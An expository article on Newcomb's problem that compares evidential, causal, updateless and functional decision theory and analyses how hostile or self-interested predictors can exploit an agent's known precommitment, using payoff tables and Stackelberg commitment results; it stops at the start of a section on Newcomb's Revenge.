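# Predictors that exploit a known precommitment in Newcomb-like problems

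## Newcomb's problem, three decision theories and precommitment

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure of the outcome. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes and a predictor that has already forecast the agent's choice and stocked the boxes accordingly. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the agent should take both boxes or only one. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both and 31.2% favoured taking one.

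An agent firmly committed to taking one box does very well in this problem, because the predictor (often named Omega) follows an announced rule that happens to reward that commitment. This doesn't show that a known commitment helps in general, and it may well hurt the agent against a DEMON, a predictor that knows the commitment and picks its own move to profit from it. Still, most of the concepts and methods used in arguments about hostile predictors come from the ordinary problem.

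### The two boxes

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor, who has been right 99% of the time, put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. She has since left, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B.

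| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that gives the highest expected value when one conditions on performing it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and taking both is strong evidence that it isn't:

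- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent therefore takes one box, and would do the same with a predictor barely better than chance. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that, for a predictor of accuracy R, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, which is true for any R above 0.5005.

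Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. The agent's choice has no effect on the contents of box B, so a CDT agent assigns some probability p to the million being there and uses the same p for both acts:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The predictor's accuracy no longer appears in the calculation, and taking two boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher whatever p is. A CDT agent who knows that it tends to take two boxes will put p at about 1%, and so will compare $10,000 for one box with $11,000 for two. The $10,000 is strange, because agents who actually take one box average $990,000.

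One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they aren't rich. The usual answer is that the predictor has rewarded irrationality. Two-boxers take all the money in front of them, but they nearly always face an empty box, while one-boxers nearly always face a full one and leave $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem could be rigged to reward a bad theory. In their example, a predictor pays only those agents who always pick the act that comes first in the alphabet. But they deny that Newcomb's problem is rigged in this way, because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, however the agent reaches that choice.

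### The rules written out

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) states the two rules in a way that makes their difference easy to see. In these rules, U is the agent's utility, D is its decision and O is whatever it has observed.

- EDT: choose the act d with the highest E[U | D = d, O]
- CDT: choose the act d with the highest E[U | do(D = d), O]

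The only change is the "do", which means setting the decision to d from outside while everything that isn't an effect of the decision stays as it was. In Newcomb's problem the prediction isn't an effect of the decision, so under CDT the decision carries no information about the prediction.

Both expectations are the agent's own. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that the literature rarely separates an agent's model of the world from the world itself, and he adds a symbol for the model to both definitions. The distinction is useful because a theory's recommendations depend on the model, which is also the source of the CDT agent's $10,000, while the earnings of the theory's followers depend on the world.

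Updateless decision theory (UDT) changes what the agent is choosing. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has its own source code and a string of data holding all its memories and sensory input, and that must return some output. The natural approach is to update on the data first and then look for the best act. A UDT agent skips the updating. It picks a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might observe, and it judges policies by its prior, the beliefs it had before observing anything. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the calculation compactly. For each possible policy f, compute

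EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over possible courses of events E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. Let f* be the policy with the highest total. When some input X arrives, the agent looks up f*(X) and does that, with no further calculation. In the ordinary Newcomb problem the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so there are only two policies worth comparing, and one-boxing wins by $990,000 to $11,000.

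Functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related to UDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares list Dai's post among the earlier work that resembles FDT. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything computes that procedure, including in the predictor's head. Yudkowsky and Soares compare agent and predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, though neither affects the other. It is hard to say how much FDT and UDT differ, because nobody has fully formalised either. MacDermott and colleagues think both rest on the same idea of dependence, and they treat FDT as ignoring observations when it evaluates options, as UDT does. They note one difference in how the theories were originally presented, which is that FDT selects the action for the current observation while UDT selects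 the whole policy. This difference doesn't change what the agent does in Newcomb's problem, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent.

### When both boxes are transparent

EDT and UDT recommend the same choice when box B is opaque, but different choices when the agent can see inside it. In the transparent version, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take one box *upon seeing it full*. If she predicted only "one box" or "two boxes", without that condition, an agent could make every prediction false by resolving to take one box if the million is missing and both boxes if it is there.

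Suppose the agent walks in and sees the million. For a CDT agent nothing has changed, and it takes both boxes. Now an EDT agent does too. Its act used to be evidence about the contents of box B, but it can see the contents, and conditional on what it sees two boxes are worth $1,001,000 and one box is worth $1,000,000. A UDT agent compares policies as they looked before it entered the room. There are four, and with a 99% accurate predictor their expected values are easy to compute:

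| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

The UDT agent follows the policy in the top row, and the EDT and CDT agents end up with $11,000 on average. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the gap to updating on the observation. Versions of CDT and EDT that chose a policy without updating would also take one box here, so the gap isn't due to the difference between causal and evidential reasoning.

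The drawback is that a UDT agent who sees $1,001,000 in transparent boxes, all of it available, leaves $1,000 behind. Many philosophers find this absurd. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz holds that two-boxing is the rational choice when the boxes are transparent, though he grants that nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million dollars. He doesn't think the rationality of a choice should be judged by how well a pattern of behaviour pays. Much of the dispute depends on whether one accepts this view.

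### What makes a precommitment binding

CDT and EDT agents can avoid this problem if they act early enough. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines people who can make resolutions that take effect automatically, with no chance to reconsider. Before the predictor makes her forecast, a CDT agent with this ability should resolve to take one box. The resolution causes the predictor to fill the box, so even a strict causal theorist can endorse it. The agent may later wish it could take both boxes, but the resolution will prevent it from doing so.

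A precommitment helps only if it is made before the prediction and the predictor responds to it. The smoking lesion problem shows why the second condition matters. In this problem, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent would eagerly accept a device that bound it to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but would reject one that bound it never to smoke. The lesion doesn't model anyone's future choices, so committing not to smoke wouldn't lower the agent's risk of cancer.

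The other party's knowledge can matter just as much as the binding. Yudkowsky discusses a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen in which Row moves first and Column moves second:

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | Row 4, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 4 |
| Row plays D | Row 3, Column 1 | Row 2, Column 2 |

Column does better with U whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and plays D, so each gets 2, although No-D and No-U would have given Row 4 and Column 3. If Column could bind itself to No-U and Row knew it, Row would switch to No-D. Column would still gain if binding itself lowered its payoff from 3 to, say, 2.8. But a private resolution that Row can't verify leaves Column worse off, because Row still plays D and Column, committed to No-U, gets 1 instead of 2.

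A precommitment that works settles the later act, either by removing the alternative or by making it unattractive, and becomes known to the other party in time to affect that party's move. An ordinary intention may do neither. Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle illustrates the difficulty. A billionaire offers an agent a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, the agent intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The agent would receive the money in the morning, before the time for drinking, and would then be free to change its mind.

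By the afternoon there's no reason left to drink. Kavka concluded that a rational person who knew this in advance couldn't form the intention. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that an agent that has sincerely formed the intention should keep to plans compatible with it, and so should drink. On either view, forming the intention doesn't change the consequences of drinking or refusing, so only the agent can hold itself to its plan.

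A penalty changes the payoffs directly. Suppose that before the predictor makes her forecast in the transparent problem, the agent places $1,001 in escrow and gets it back only if it takes one box. If it then sees the million, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 less the forfeited $1,001, which is $999,999. Taking one box brings $1,000,000, a dollar more, so both CDT and EDT agents will leave the thousand. They will also leave it when the other box is empty, because taking both would then lose them a dollar overall. The escrow is therefore worth $990,000 on average, $10 less than the best policy. A contract that penalised two-boxing only when the box was full would recover the $10.

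An EDT agent might not pay into the escrow. It has a reason to pay only if it foresees that without the escrow it will take both boxes once it sees them. If it instead compares "escrow, then one box" with "no escrow, then one box", it finds the same prize in both and no reason to pay. McClennen calls an agent that plans around its own future choices in this way a "sophisticated chooser". Such agents tend to lose a little each time to the cost of binding themselves, which a "resolute" chooser avoids by sticking to the plan without being bound.

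Resoluteness is a disposition, a settled fact about how the agent will behave. It resembles Kavka's intention in that nobody enforces it, but a good predictor can detect it as easily as she can read a contract. Yudkowsky relies heavily on this point. Newcomb's predictor is about equally good at forecasting agents who bound themselves last week and agents who decide on the spot. So agents who decide to one-box at the last moment leave with as much money as those who precommitted, although a causal theorist will correctly object that only the early resolvers caused the box to be full.

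This is why Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents don't need binding precommitments. They already act as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act, and the predictor responds to that. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, keeps the recommendations but attributes them to something like cooperation with one's past self rather than to decision theory. People who think it mad to leave $1,000 in plain view may find it easier to accept as honoring an earlier plan.

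### An agent that knows it will take one box

A disposition to one-box may seem unreliable once the agent knows it has one. Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, considers a very accurate but fallible predictor and an agent who knows it has the character of a one-boxer. The agent can infer that the predictor has forecast one-boxing, and so that both boxes contain money. Pruss writes that it is then "quite obvious" that the agent should take both. The agent may expect to take only one, but people often foresee that they will fail to act rationally.

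By contrast, an agent that knows it is a two-boxer infers that box B is empty and takes both boxes, as its principles recommend. On this argument, principles that favour one-boxing are peculiarly defective because an agent that discovers it is firmly committed to them has reason to violate them.

For EDT this seems right, at least if the predictor works from character alone. Once the agent knows its character, its act gives no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT switches to recommending both boxes, as it does when the boxes are transparent. This seems not to hold if the predictor has followed the agent's whole deliberation, including any last-minute encounter with Pruss's argument. She would then probably have predicted that an agent the argument would persuade would take both boxes, whatever it believed about its character, and left its box empty.

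A binding policy blocks the argument more directly, because it leaves the agent no second choice to make. An agent with an irrevocable resolution can't act on what it has learned, and one with $1,001 in escrow would lose a dollar by doing so. For a UDT agent, learning "I am a one-boxer and the box is full" is an observation the policy already covers. A policy that made an exception for it would be a two-boxer's policy and would earn what two-boxers earn.

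Pruss could answer that this only shows it can be useful to be incapable of a rational act. He accepts that an agent may regret being a two-boxer, but thinks little follows from it, since a madman who tortured everyone who held some correct principle would give them reason to regret holding it. The comparison isn't close, because the madman picks his victims by the principle they hold, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do. Still, the argument does show that agents whose commitment is only a belief about their own character can reason their way out of it, and that a predictor who knows them well will expect them to.

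### How a predictor could be right

How much an agent's last-minute reasoning matters depends on how the predictor makes her predictions, which most discussions don't explain. Neal describes a predictor with no special powers who sorts people into categories by traits such as education, birthplace and height, and who has data on how often people in each category take one box. In one of his examples, 80% of the population belong to a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category where 55% do. With some randomising to make her equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, the predictor can be right 77% of the time, far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT start to disagree.

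However, if the agent knows its own category and how the predictor treats that category, its choice gives it no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Neal thinks a predictor could avoid this by keeping her categories secret. He argues that taking both boxes would still be rational, because the choice and the prediction are linked by common causes, such as upbringing, that the choice doesn't affect. His argument relies on the same intuition that leads people to favor smoking in the lesion problem, so it may not persuade a convinced one-boxer.

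Neal believes a predictor could reach near-perfect accuracy, say 99.99%, with human beings only by simulating their thoughts in detail, which is far beyond present technology and may be impossible. A program running on an ordinary digital computer would be much easier to predict, since someone could copy it. If the simulation of a human would be conscious, the agent can't tell whether it is the real person or the simulation the predictor will use to make her forecast. If it is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the real box to be filled. Assume the agent gives the two possibilities equal weight and cares about the real person's winnings either way. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is the real person. The average advantage is $499,500, so even CDT recommends one-boxing.

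In all of these stories the predictor applies a rule and has no stake in the result. She fills the box for one-boxers because the problem says so, and the problem specifies no loss to her from doing it. Row, in McClennen's game, does have a stake. When Column bound itself, Row moved to No-D because the binding made that the better move for Row, and the move happened to benefit Column too. What happens to an agent with a known commitment if the predictor has interests that conflict with the agent's?

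## The DEMON case: a predictor that plays against a known commitment

A DEMON forecasts as reliably as Omega but then makes whatever move is best for her. Whether an agent should commit itself where she can see depends mostly on what she wants and whether she is still free to respond.

### A predictor who always leaves the box empty

The simplest way to make Newcomb's predictor hostile is to have her always leave box B empty. Taking both boxes then earns $1,000, and taking only box B earns nothing. If the agent knows it is facing this predictor, no decision theory recommends one-boxing. EDT recommends it in the original problem because one-boxing is evidence that box B contains a million dollars, but here the box is empty whatever the agent chooses. A UDT agent can follow a policy of taking one box from Omega and both from the hostile predictor.

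Suppose instead that the agent can't tell hostile predictors from Omegas. A share h of predictors is hostile, and the rest are infallible Omegas. One-boxers then earn (1 − h) × $1,000,000 on average and two-boxers earn $1,000 from every predictor, so one-boxing is the better policy as long as h is below 0.999. (If the Omegas are right only 99% of the time, the threshold drops to about 0.99898.) With half the predictors hostile, one-boxers still average $500,000. EDT and UDT therefore recommend one box unless nearly every predictor is hostile, while CDT recommends both boxes whatever h is.

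So hostility alone changes little. The hostile predictor can cost a one-boxer only the $1,000 it would have gained by taking both boxes, and a chance at a million dollars easily makes up for that. She would leave the box empty whatever she predicted, so a committed one-boxer loses no more to her than someone who picks one box on a whim. The commitment itself hurts the agent only if the predictor acts differently because of it.

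### A predictor with something to gain

In the next game the predictor picks the column and has payoffs of her own.

| | Predictor plays Left | Predictor plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays Up | Agent 2, predictor 1 | Agent 4, predictor 0 |
| Agent plays Down | Agent 1, predictor 0 | Agent 3, predictor 1 |

The game is a common teaching example. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses it with each of the agent's payoffs lowered by 1. The predictor earns 1 if she answers Up with Left or Down with Right, and 0 otherwise. The agent always wants her to play Right. But whether she plays Left or Right, the agent gets 1 more from Up than from Down.

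Because of that last fact, a CDT agent plays Up. The predictor foresees this and plays Left, so the agent gets 2. An EDT agent reasons that she will almost certainly have played Left if it plays Up, and Right if it plays Down, so it plays Down and gets 3. A UDT agent also plays Down, at least if it doesn't randomise.

This is Newcomb's problem on a smaller scale, with Down as one-boxing and Right as the full box. The smaller scale does make a difference to how good the predictor has to be. If she forecasts correctly with probability r, then

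- Up is worth 2r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 2r
- Down is worth 3r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + 2r

and Down is better only if r is above 0.75. In Newcomb's problem anything above 0.5005 was enough, because the million is a thousand times larger than the sum the agent gives up to get it. Here the better column is worth only twice what the agent gives up by playing Down. With a 99% accurate predictor, Down averages 2.98 and Up averages 2.02.

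This predictor plays Right against Down because she gets 1 from Right and would get nothing from Left, not because any rule requires her to reward Down. So an agent with a known commitment to Down does well against a predictor who acts only in her own interest.

### Rule-bound, responsive and committed predictors

The original Newcomb predictor is *rule-bound*, meaning that she gives a fixed reward for each forecast, even if she could gain by doing otherwise. Forum discussions of Omega usually take this for granted. *my fundamental question about omega*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Omega as a perfect predictor who is "not malevolent", in the sense of being indifferent to the agent. A commenter replied that her motives don't matter, because a proper Omega problem specifies exactly how she responds in every possible case. The commenter seems right, since an agent that knows the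 whole rule can work out what each policy earns without knowing why the rule exists.

A *responsive* predictor picks the move that best serves her own goals, given her forecast. In the game above, she behaves exactly like a rule-bound predictor who plays Right whenever she forecasts Down, so an agent that played only this game couldn't tell which one it was facing.

The difference appears if we swap the predictor's two payoffs in each row, so that she earns 1 by answering Up with Right or Down with Left. The rule-bound predictor still plays Right against Down, but the responsive one sees that the agent is committed to Down and plays Left, so the agent gets 1. If the agent had been free to play Up, the responsive predictor would have foreseen that and played Right, and the agent would have gotten 4. Here the predictor does use the commitment against the agent, who gets 3 less as a result.

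CDT, EDT and UDT agents that know her payoffs all play Up and collect 4, so they avoid this loss. The agent that loses is one that committed to Down in advance, expecting the usual sort of predictor. Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which agents disposed to take one box also do worse.

Changing the best commitment also takes far fewer of these predictors than of the predictors that always leave the box empty. Suppose a share k of responsive predictors have the swapped payoffs, and the agent must commit before it knows which kind it will meet. Committing to Down earns 3(1 − k) + k = 3 − 2k on average, and committing to Up earns 2(1 − k) + 4k = 2 + 2k. Up is the better commitment once k passes one quarter, whereas one-boxing remained the better policy until 99.9% of predictors were hostile. The threshold is lower partly because the stakes are more even,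 and partly because the predictor with swapped payoffs rewards Up as well as punishing Down, while the one that left the box empty punished one-boxers but gave two-boxers nothing extra.

A *committed* predictor sticks to a move she fixed in advance, whatever she forecasts. If she is committed to Left, Up earns 2 and Down earns 1. Playing Down is no longer evidence that she has played Right, so EDT and CDT both recommend Up. UDT does too, provided that the agent's policy did not influence her commitment. An agent bound to Down gets 1. The predictor who always leaves box B empty is also committed, since her forecast doesn't affect what she does.

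With a perfectly accurate predictor, the agent's earnings are:

| Predictor | CDT | EDT | Agent bound to Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-bound, plays Right if she forecasts Down and Left otherwise | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Responsive, original payoffs | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Responsive, swapped payoffs | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Committed to Left | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A UDT agent that doesn't randomise earns the same as the EDT agent in every row. The EDT agent never earns less than the amount in the last column, because it sees which row it is in before it acts.

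### Why it can pay to move first

Game theorists study known commitments with the leader-follower, or Stackelberg, model. The leader commits to a course of action, and the follower sees the commitment and picks the best reply. In the standard example, two firms compete on quantity, and a firm that can commit to its output before its rival chooses may earn much more than if both chose at once.

As in McClennen's game, the commitment must be binding and the other player must see it before moving. Conitzer makes both conditions part of the model. If an agent merely announces "I'll play Down", the predictor still plays Left, because she knows that when the agent moves, Up will give it one more than Down.

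A DEMON's ability to read the agent's dispositions therefore helps the agent here. If she couldn't see that the agent was committed to Down, she would expect Up and play Left, and the agent would get 1.

Commitment helps in the original game because the two players' interests partly coincide. The predictor wants to match her column to the agent's row and is equally happy with Up/Left and Down/Right, while the agent prefers Down/Right. A free agent can't get that outcome, because it would want to switch to Up if she played Right, and she can foresee this. If the agent binds itself to Down, it can no longer switch, so her best reply is Right. With the swapped payoffs, the agent gains nothing by binding itself to Down. The predictor already expects a free agent to play Up, and her best reply to Up is the column the agent wants.

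Several general results favour leaders. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) points out that a leader who can commit to a mixture (a set of odds over actions) can always get at least as much as in the Nash equilibrium she likes best, by committing to her part of it. This guarantee does not hold if she can commit only to a single action. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) similarly conclude that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a whole, are at least as high as her payoffs in Nash equilibrium and in correlated equilibrium, where the players can coordinate through a shared random signal.

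These results concern the best commitment, chosen by a leader who knows the follower's payoffs. A known commitment can still hurt an agent that picked it for some other game. The agent that earned 1 against the swapped payoffs was also a leader, but a better-informed leader in its place would have committed to Up.

*Computing Optimal Commitments* also studies leaders who can promise payments that depend on the outcome. To get the follower to choose a particular reply, the leader has to make up the difference between the follower's payoff from that reply and its payoff from the best alternative. In the original game, an agent could play Up and bind itself to pay the predictor 1 if she plays Right. She would then be indifferent between the columns, so a slightly larger payment would lead her to choose Right, and the agent would keep almost 3. This is nearly what the agent gets by binding itself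 to Down, without having to play the row that gives it a lower payoff. The contract has to be binding because an agent that already has its 4 would prefer not to pay.

### Is this a different decision or a different theory?

Conitzer thinks most game theorists would regard a game with a commitment stage as a different game, in which someone moves earlier, and not as a new account of rational play. Causal theorists can take the same view of a DEMON. Up is rational for an agent choosing now, and binding itself to Down is rational for an agent choosing before the forecast, just as binding itself to one-boxing is in the original problem.

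*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an essay from the same forum tradition as the posts on Omega, discusses what an agent should do if it expects to face some Newcomb-like problem but doesn't know its exact form. This is much harder to answer once responsive predictors are possible. If every predictor is an Omega, "be the sort of agent that takes one box" is good enough. If some predictors reward Down and others punish it, an agent needs a policy that depends on which predictor it meets, and a way to tell them apart. A UDT agent can have such a policy, but the policy is only as good as the agent's information about the predictor, and a DEMON has an incentive to pass for an Omega.

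Another approach, in Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), drops the commitment stage and changes what the players assume about each other. It assumes that if either player had chosen differently, the other would have anticipated it. Nash's reasoning, like CDT's, instead holds the other player's move fixed when a player considers changing their own. Fourny's procedure repeatedly eliminates any outcome that gives a player less than that player could guarantee from the remaining outcomes.

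The procedure requires that no player be indifferent between any two outcomes. The Up/Down game violates this, but Fourny suggests removing ties with small adjustments to the payoffs. Suppose the predictor gets 0.1 at Down/Left and 1.1 at Down/Right. The agent can guarantee itself 2 by playing Up, so the procedure eliminates Down/Left, where the agent gets 1. The predictor can guarantee herself 0.1 by playing Left, so the procedure also eliminates Up/Right, where she gets 0. Of the two remaining outcomes, Up/Left gives the agent 2 and Down/Right gives it 3, so the procedure eliminates Up/Left and only Down/Right remains.

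This agrees with EDT, and neither player had to bind itself. I doubt it would persuade a causal theorist, because it relies on the assumption that the forecast would have been different, which a causal theorist considers irrelevant once the forecast is in the past. It also assumes more symmetry than a DEMON allows. Fourny's players both foresee each other perfectly, but here only one player is a predictor, and the agent may not know her payoffs. The solution doesn't exist in every game.

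### Committing to odds

Committing to Down earns 3, but an agent that can commit to playing each action with some probability may do better. Let p be the probability that the agent plays Up, and suppose the predictor can forecast p but not which action the agent will end up playing. Conitzer describes a way to find the best commitment. Applied here, the method is to take each reply the predictor might make, find the p that earns the agent the most among those that make that reply optimal for the predictor, and then compare the results.

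- Left is her best reply if p is at least 0.5. The agent gets 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, which is highest at p = 1, for a payoff of 2.
- Right is her best reply if p is at most 0.5. The agent gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which is highest at p = 0.5, for a payoff of 3.5.

At exactly even odds, the DEMON is indifferent between Left and Right. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) uses the usual definition of a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which breaks ties in the leader's favour, and by that definition the agent gets the full 3.5. But a DEMON could play Left instead, leaving the agent with 1.5. The agent should therefore play Up slightly less than half the time. At 49%, Right is strictly better for the DEMON, and the agent gets 3.49.

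The agent has little room for error, because at 51% the predictor switches to Left and the agent's payoff falls to 1.51. An agent that thinks the predictor's estimate of its odds might be off by five percentage points would do better to aim for 44%, for a fairly safe payoff of 3.44.

The gain also depends on the DEMON seeing only the odds. If the agent instead uses dice to decide which action to commit to, she sees the result before she replies. If she can foresee how the dice will fall, she answers each Up with Left and each Down with Right. The agent then averages 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p, so any chance of playing Up lowers its payoff. Being able to keep its dice private from a very good predictor is therefore worth up to half a point to the agent here, and it can matter much more in games of pure conflict.

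The agent then has to obey the dice. If the dice come up Down, playing Up would still yield one more, so a CDT agent will disobey unless it is bound to obey. The predictor expects this and treats it as an agent that always plays Up. A UDT agent adopts obedience as part of its policy. An EDT agent will use the dice if it can treat "throw and obey" as a single act.

The same trick works on Newcomb's predictor if she fills box B whenever she thinks one-boxing is more likely than not. An agent that one-boxes 51% of the time finds the million there and also takes the other $1,000 the remaining 49% of the time, for an average of $1,000,490. *Cheating Omega*, a forum post about this kind of strategy, supposes that Omega's goal is to cause one-boxing and asks whether Omega should punish such agents by leaning towards predictions of two-boxing. A predictor with a goal might change her rule to serve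 it, which would make her a responsive predictor.

If the agent can commit to playing each action with a chosen probability, it can do better than committing to Down with certainty. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, except in games with certain kinds of ties, a single action can be the leader's best commitment only if it and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium. In the Up/Down game, the predictor strictly prefers Right when the agent is sure to play Down, so the agent can shift a little probability to Up without changing the predictor's reply. Up has a higher payoff than Down against Right, so this shift raises the agent's expected payoff. Such a shift fails to help only when no other action has a higher payoff against the follower's reply, and then the leader would have no reason to switch actions even without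 a commitment.

However, the agent's extra half point lowers the predictor's payoff. She earns 1, the most she can get in this game, against plain Down, but only 0.51 against an agent that plays Up 49% of the time. She would have done better to commit to Left before the agent settled its odds, because an agent that knew of her commitment would have played Up, giving her 1 and itself 2. By pushing for 3.49, the agent gives her a motive to commit first, which she would not have if it settled for 3, and the game starts to become a contest of rival commitments.

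### When the predictor gains only what the agent loses

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. The predictor's best reply to a commitment is then automatically the reply that is worst for the agent, and all the agent can do is choose the commitment whose worst case is least bad. Its payoff is

max over σ of min over s of u(σ, s)

where σ is the agent's odds, s is the predictor's move and u is the agent's payoff. This is the maximin value, and a strategy that achieves it is a maximin strategy. Conitzer introduces maximin as the strategy of an extremely conservative player, who assumes that the opponent will always manage to find the worst possible reply. Against a DEMON in a zero-sum game, that assumption is simply accurate.

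By John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the maximin value is also the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold the agent by choosing her own odds well. Two competent players moving simultaneously would therefore expect this value anyway. So a leader in a zero-sum game can't gain by committing, but it doesn't lose either, provided it commits to the right odds and the follower sees only the odds.

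For example, a predictor who has to pay any winnings out of her own pocket will always leave box B empty, because filling it could only cost her money. The best the agent can guarantee is then the $1,000 it gets by taking both boxes. Committing to take both makes no difference to its payoff, while committing to take only box B costs it $1,000. If the agent's payoffs in the Up/Down game came out of the predictor's pocket, she would likewise always play Left, and the agent could do no better than 2.

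In both of those games a single action achieves the maximin value, so it doesn't matter how much the predictor foresees. It does matter in hide-and-seek, because a hider committed to one place loses every time to a seeker who knows about the commitment.

In a game with fixed payoffs, an agent that can't hide the results of its randomizing from a hostile predictor can still choose the action with the best worst case, and no amount of foresight will push its payoff below that. People sometimes treat any contest with a hostile predictor as hopeless. *The Unexpected Clanging*, a forum puzzle in which a powerful predictor acts against the agent's own expectations, concludes that one has to accept that a sufficiently powerful agent may be able to do this, and a commenter calls adversarial simulation by such a being "obviously unsolvable". This may be fair for a predictor who responds to the agent's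 beliefs, but it's too pessimistic for a game with fixed payoffs.

### Not knowing who moves first

So far the agent has known whether the predictor was still free to respond. In *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001), the agent doesn't know this. The boxes are the usual ones, but Predictor may have already forecast the agent's choice and filled box B if he expected the agent to take only that box. Or he may wait until the agent has chosen, then put a million in box B if the agent took only that one. He moves first in about half of cases like this.

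There is also a Metapredictor, who has an excellent record of predicting both Predictor and the agent. She tells the agent that either it will take both boxes and Predictor will make his move afterwards, or it will take only box B and Predictor has already made his move.

This case is no harder for an EDT agent than the original problem. If the agent takes one box, Predictor has very probably foreseen that and the million is in box B. If it takes both, Predictor watches it do so and leaves box B empty. A UDT agent compares the same two results. Both agents take one box and collect the million.

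A CDT agent needs to know whether its choice can affect what is in the box, and that depends on whether Predictor is still waiting. Let q be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that he is. If he is waiting, taking one box causes him to pay a million and so beats taking both by $999,000. If he has already moved, taking both is better by $1,000. The causal advantage of one-boxing is therefore

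q × $999,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000q − $1,000

which is positive whenever q is above 0.1%.

If the agent trusts the Metapredictor completely, it believes that Predictor is waiting if and only if the agent will take both boxes, so q is its credence that it will take both. If it expects to take both, it should conclude that its choice will determine what goes into the box, and so that it ought to take one. But once it expects to take one, it should conclude that the contents are already fixed, and so that it ought to take both. Each decision gives the agent a reason to change its mind, so, as Bostrom observes, this goes on without end.

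A causal theorist might reply that the agent should settle at 0.1% confidence that it will take both boxes, where the two acts are equally good and it has no reason to shift toward either. If the agent then chose at those odds, it would average about $999,001. But CDT no longer favors either act at that point. The agent does well because it happens to take one box 99.9% of the time, though CDT equally permits taking both.

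The loop is also fragile, because it continues only if the agent trusts the Metapredictor's statement to better than 99.9%. Bostrom gives the Metapredictor an excellent but not perfect track record. Suppose her statements are true 99% of the time. An agent that is certain it will take one box should still give a 1% chance that Predictor is about to watch it choose. At q = 1%, one-boxing has a causal advantage of $9,000, so CDT recommends one box and the reasoning stops there.

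More even payoffs make the loop much harder to escape. Suppose that in the original Up/Down game, the predictor may either have chosen her column already or be waiting to see the agent's row. A metapredictor predicts that either the agent will play Up and she is waiting, or it will play Down and she has already moved. If she is waiting, she will answer Down with Right, which earns the agent 3, and Up with Left, which earns it 2. If she has already moved, Up earns one more than Down. The CDT agent should therefore play Down if it thinks she is probably waiting, and Up if it thinks she has probably moved. But as long as the metapredictor is right more than half the time, an agent that expects to play Up will think she is probably waiting and so have a reason to play Down, while one that expects to play Down will think she has probably moved and so have a reason to play Up.

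An agent that binds itself to Down beforehand gets 3 regardless of who moves first, because the predictor either foresees Down or sees it, and responds with Right. A CDT agent would bind itself this way if it could, even if it didn't know whether the predictor would move before or after it.

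## Newcomb's Revenge and predictors that penalise one decision theory

An agent that commits to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem may do worse in a second game, because a predictor can base that game's payoffs on what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's Revenge

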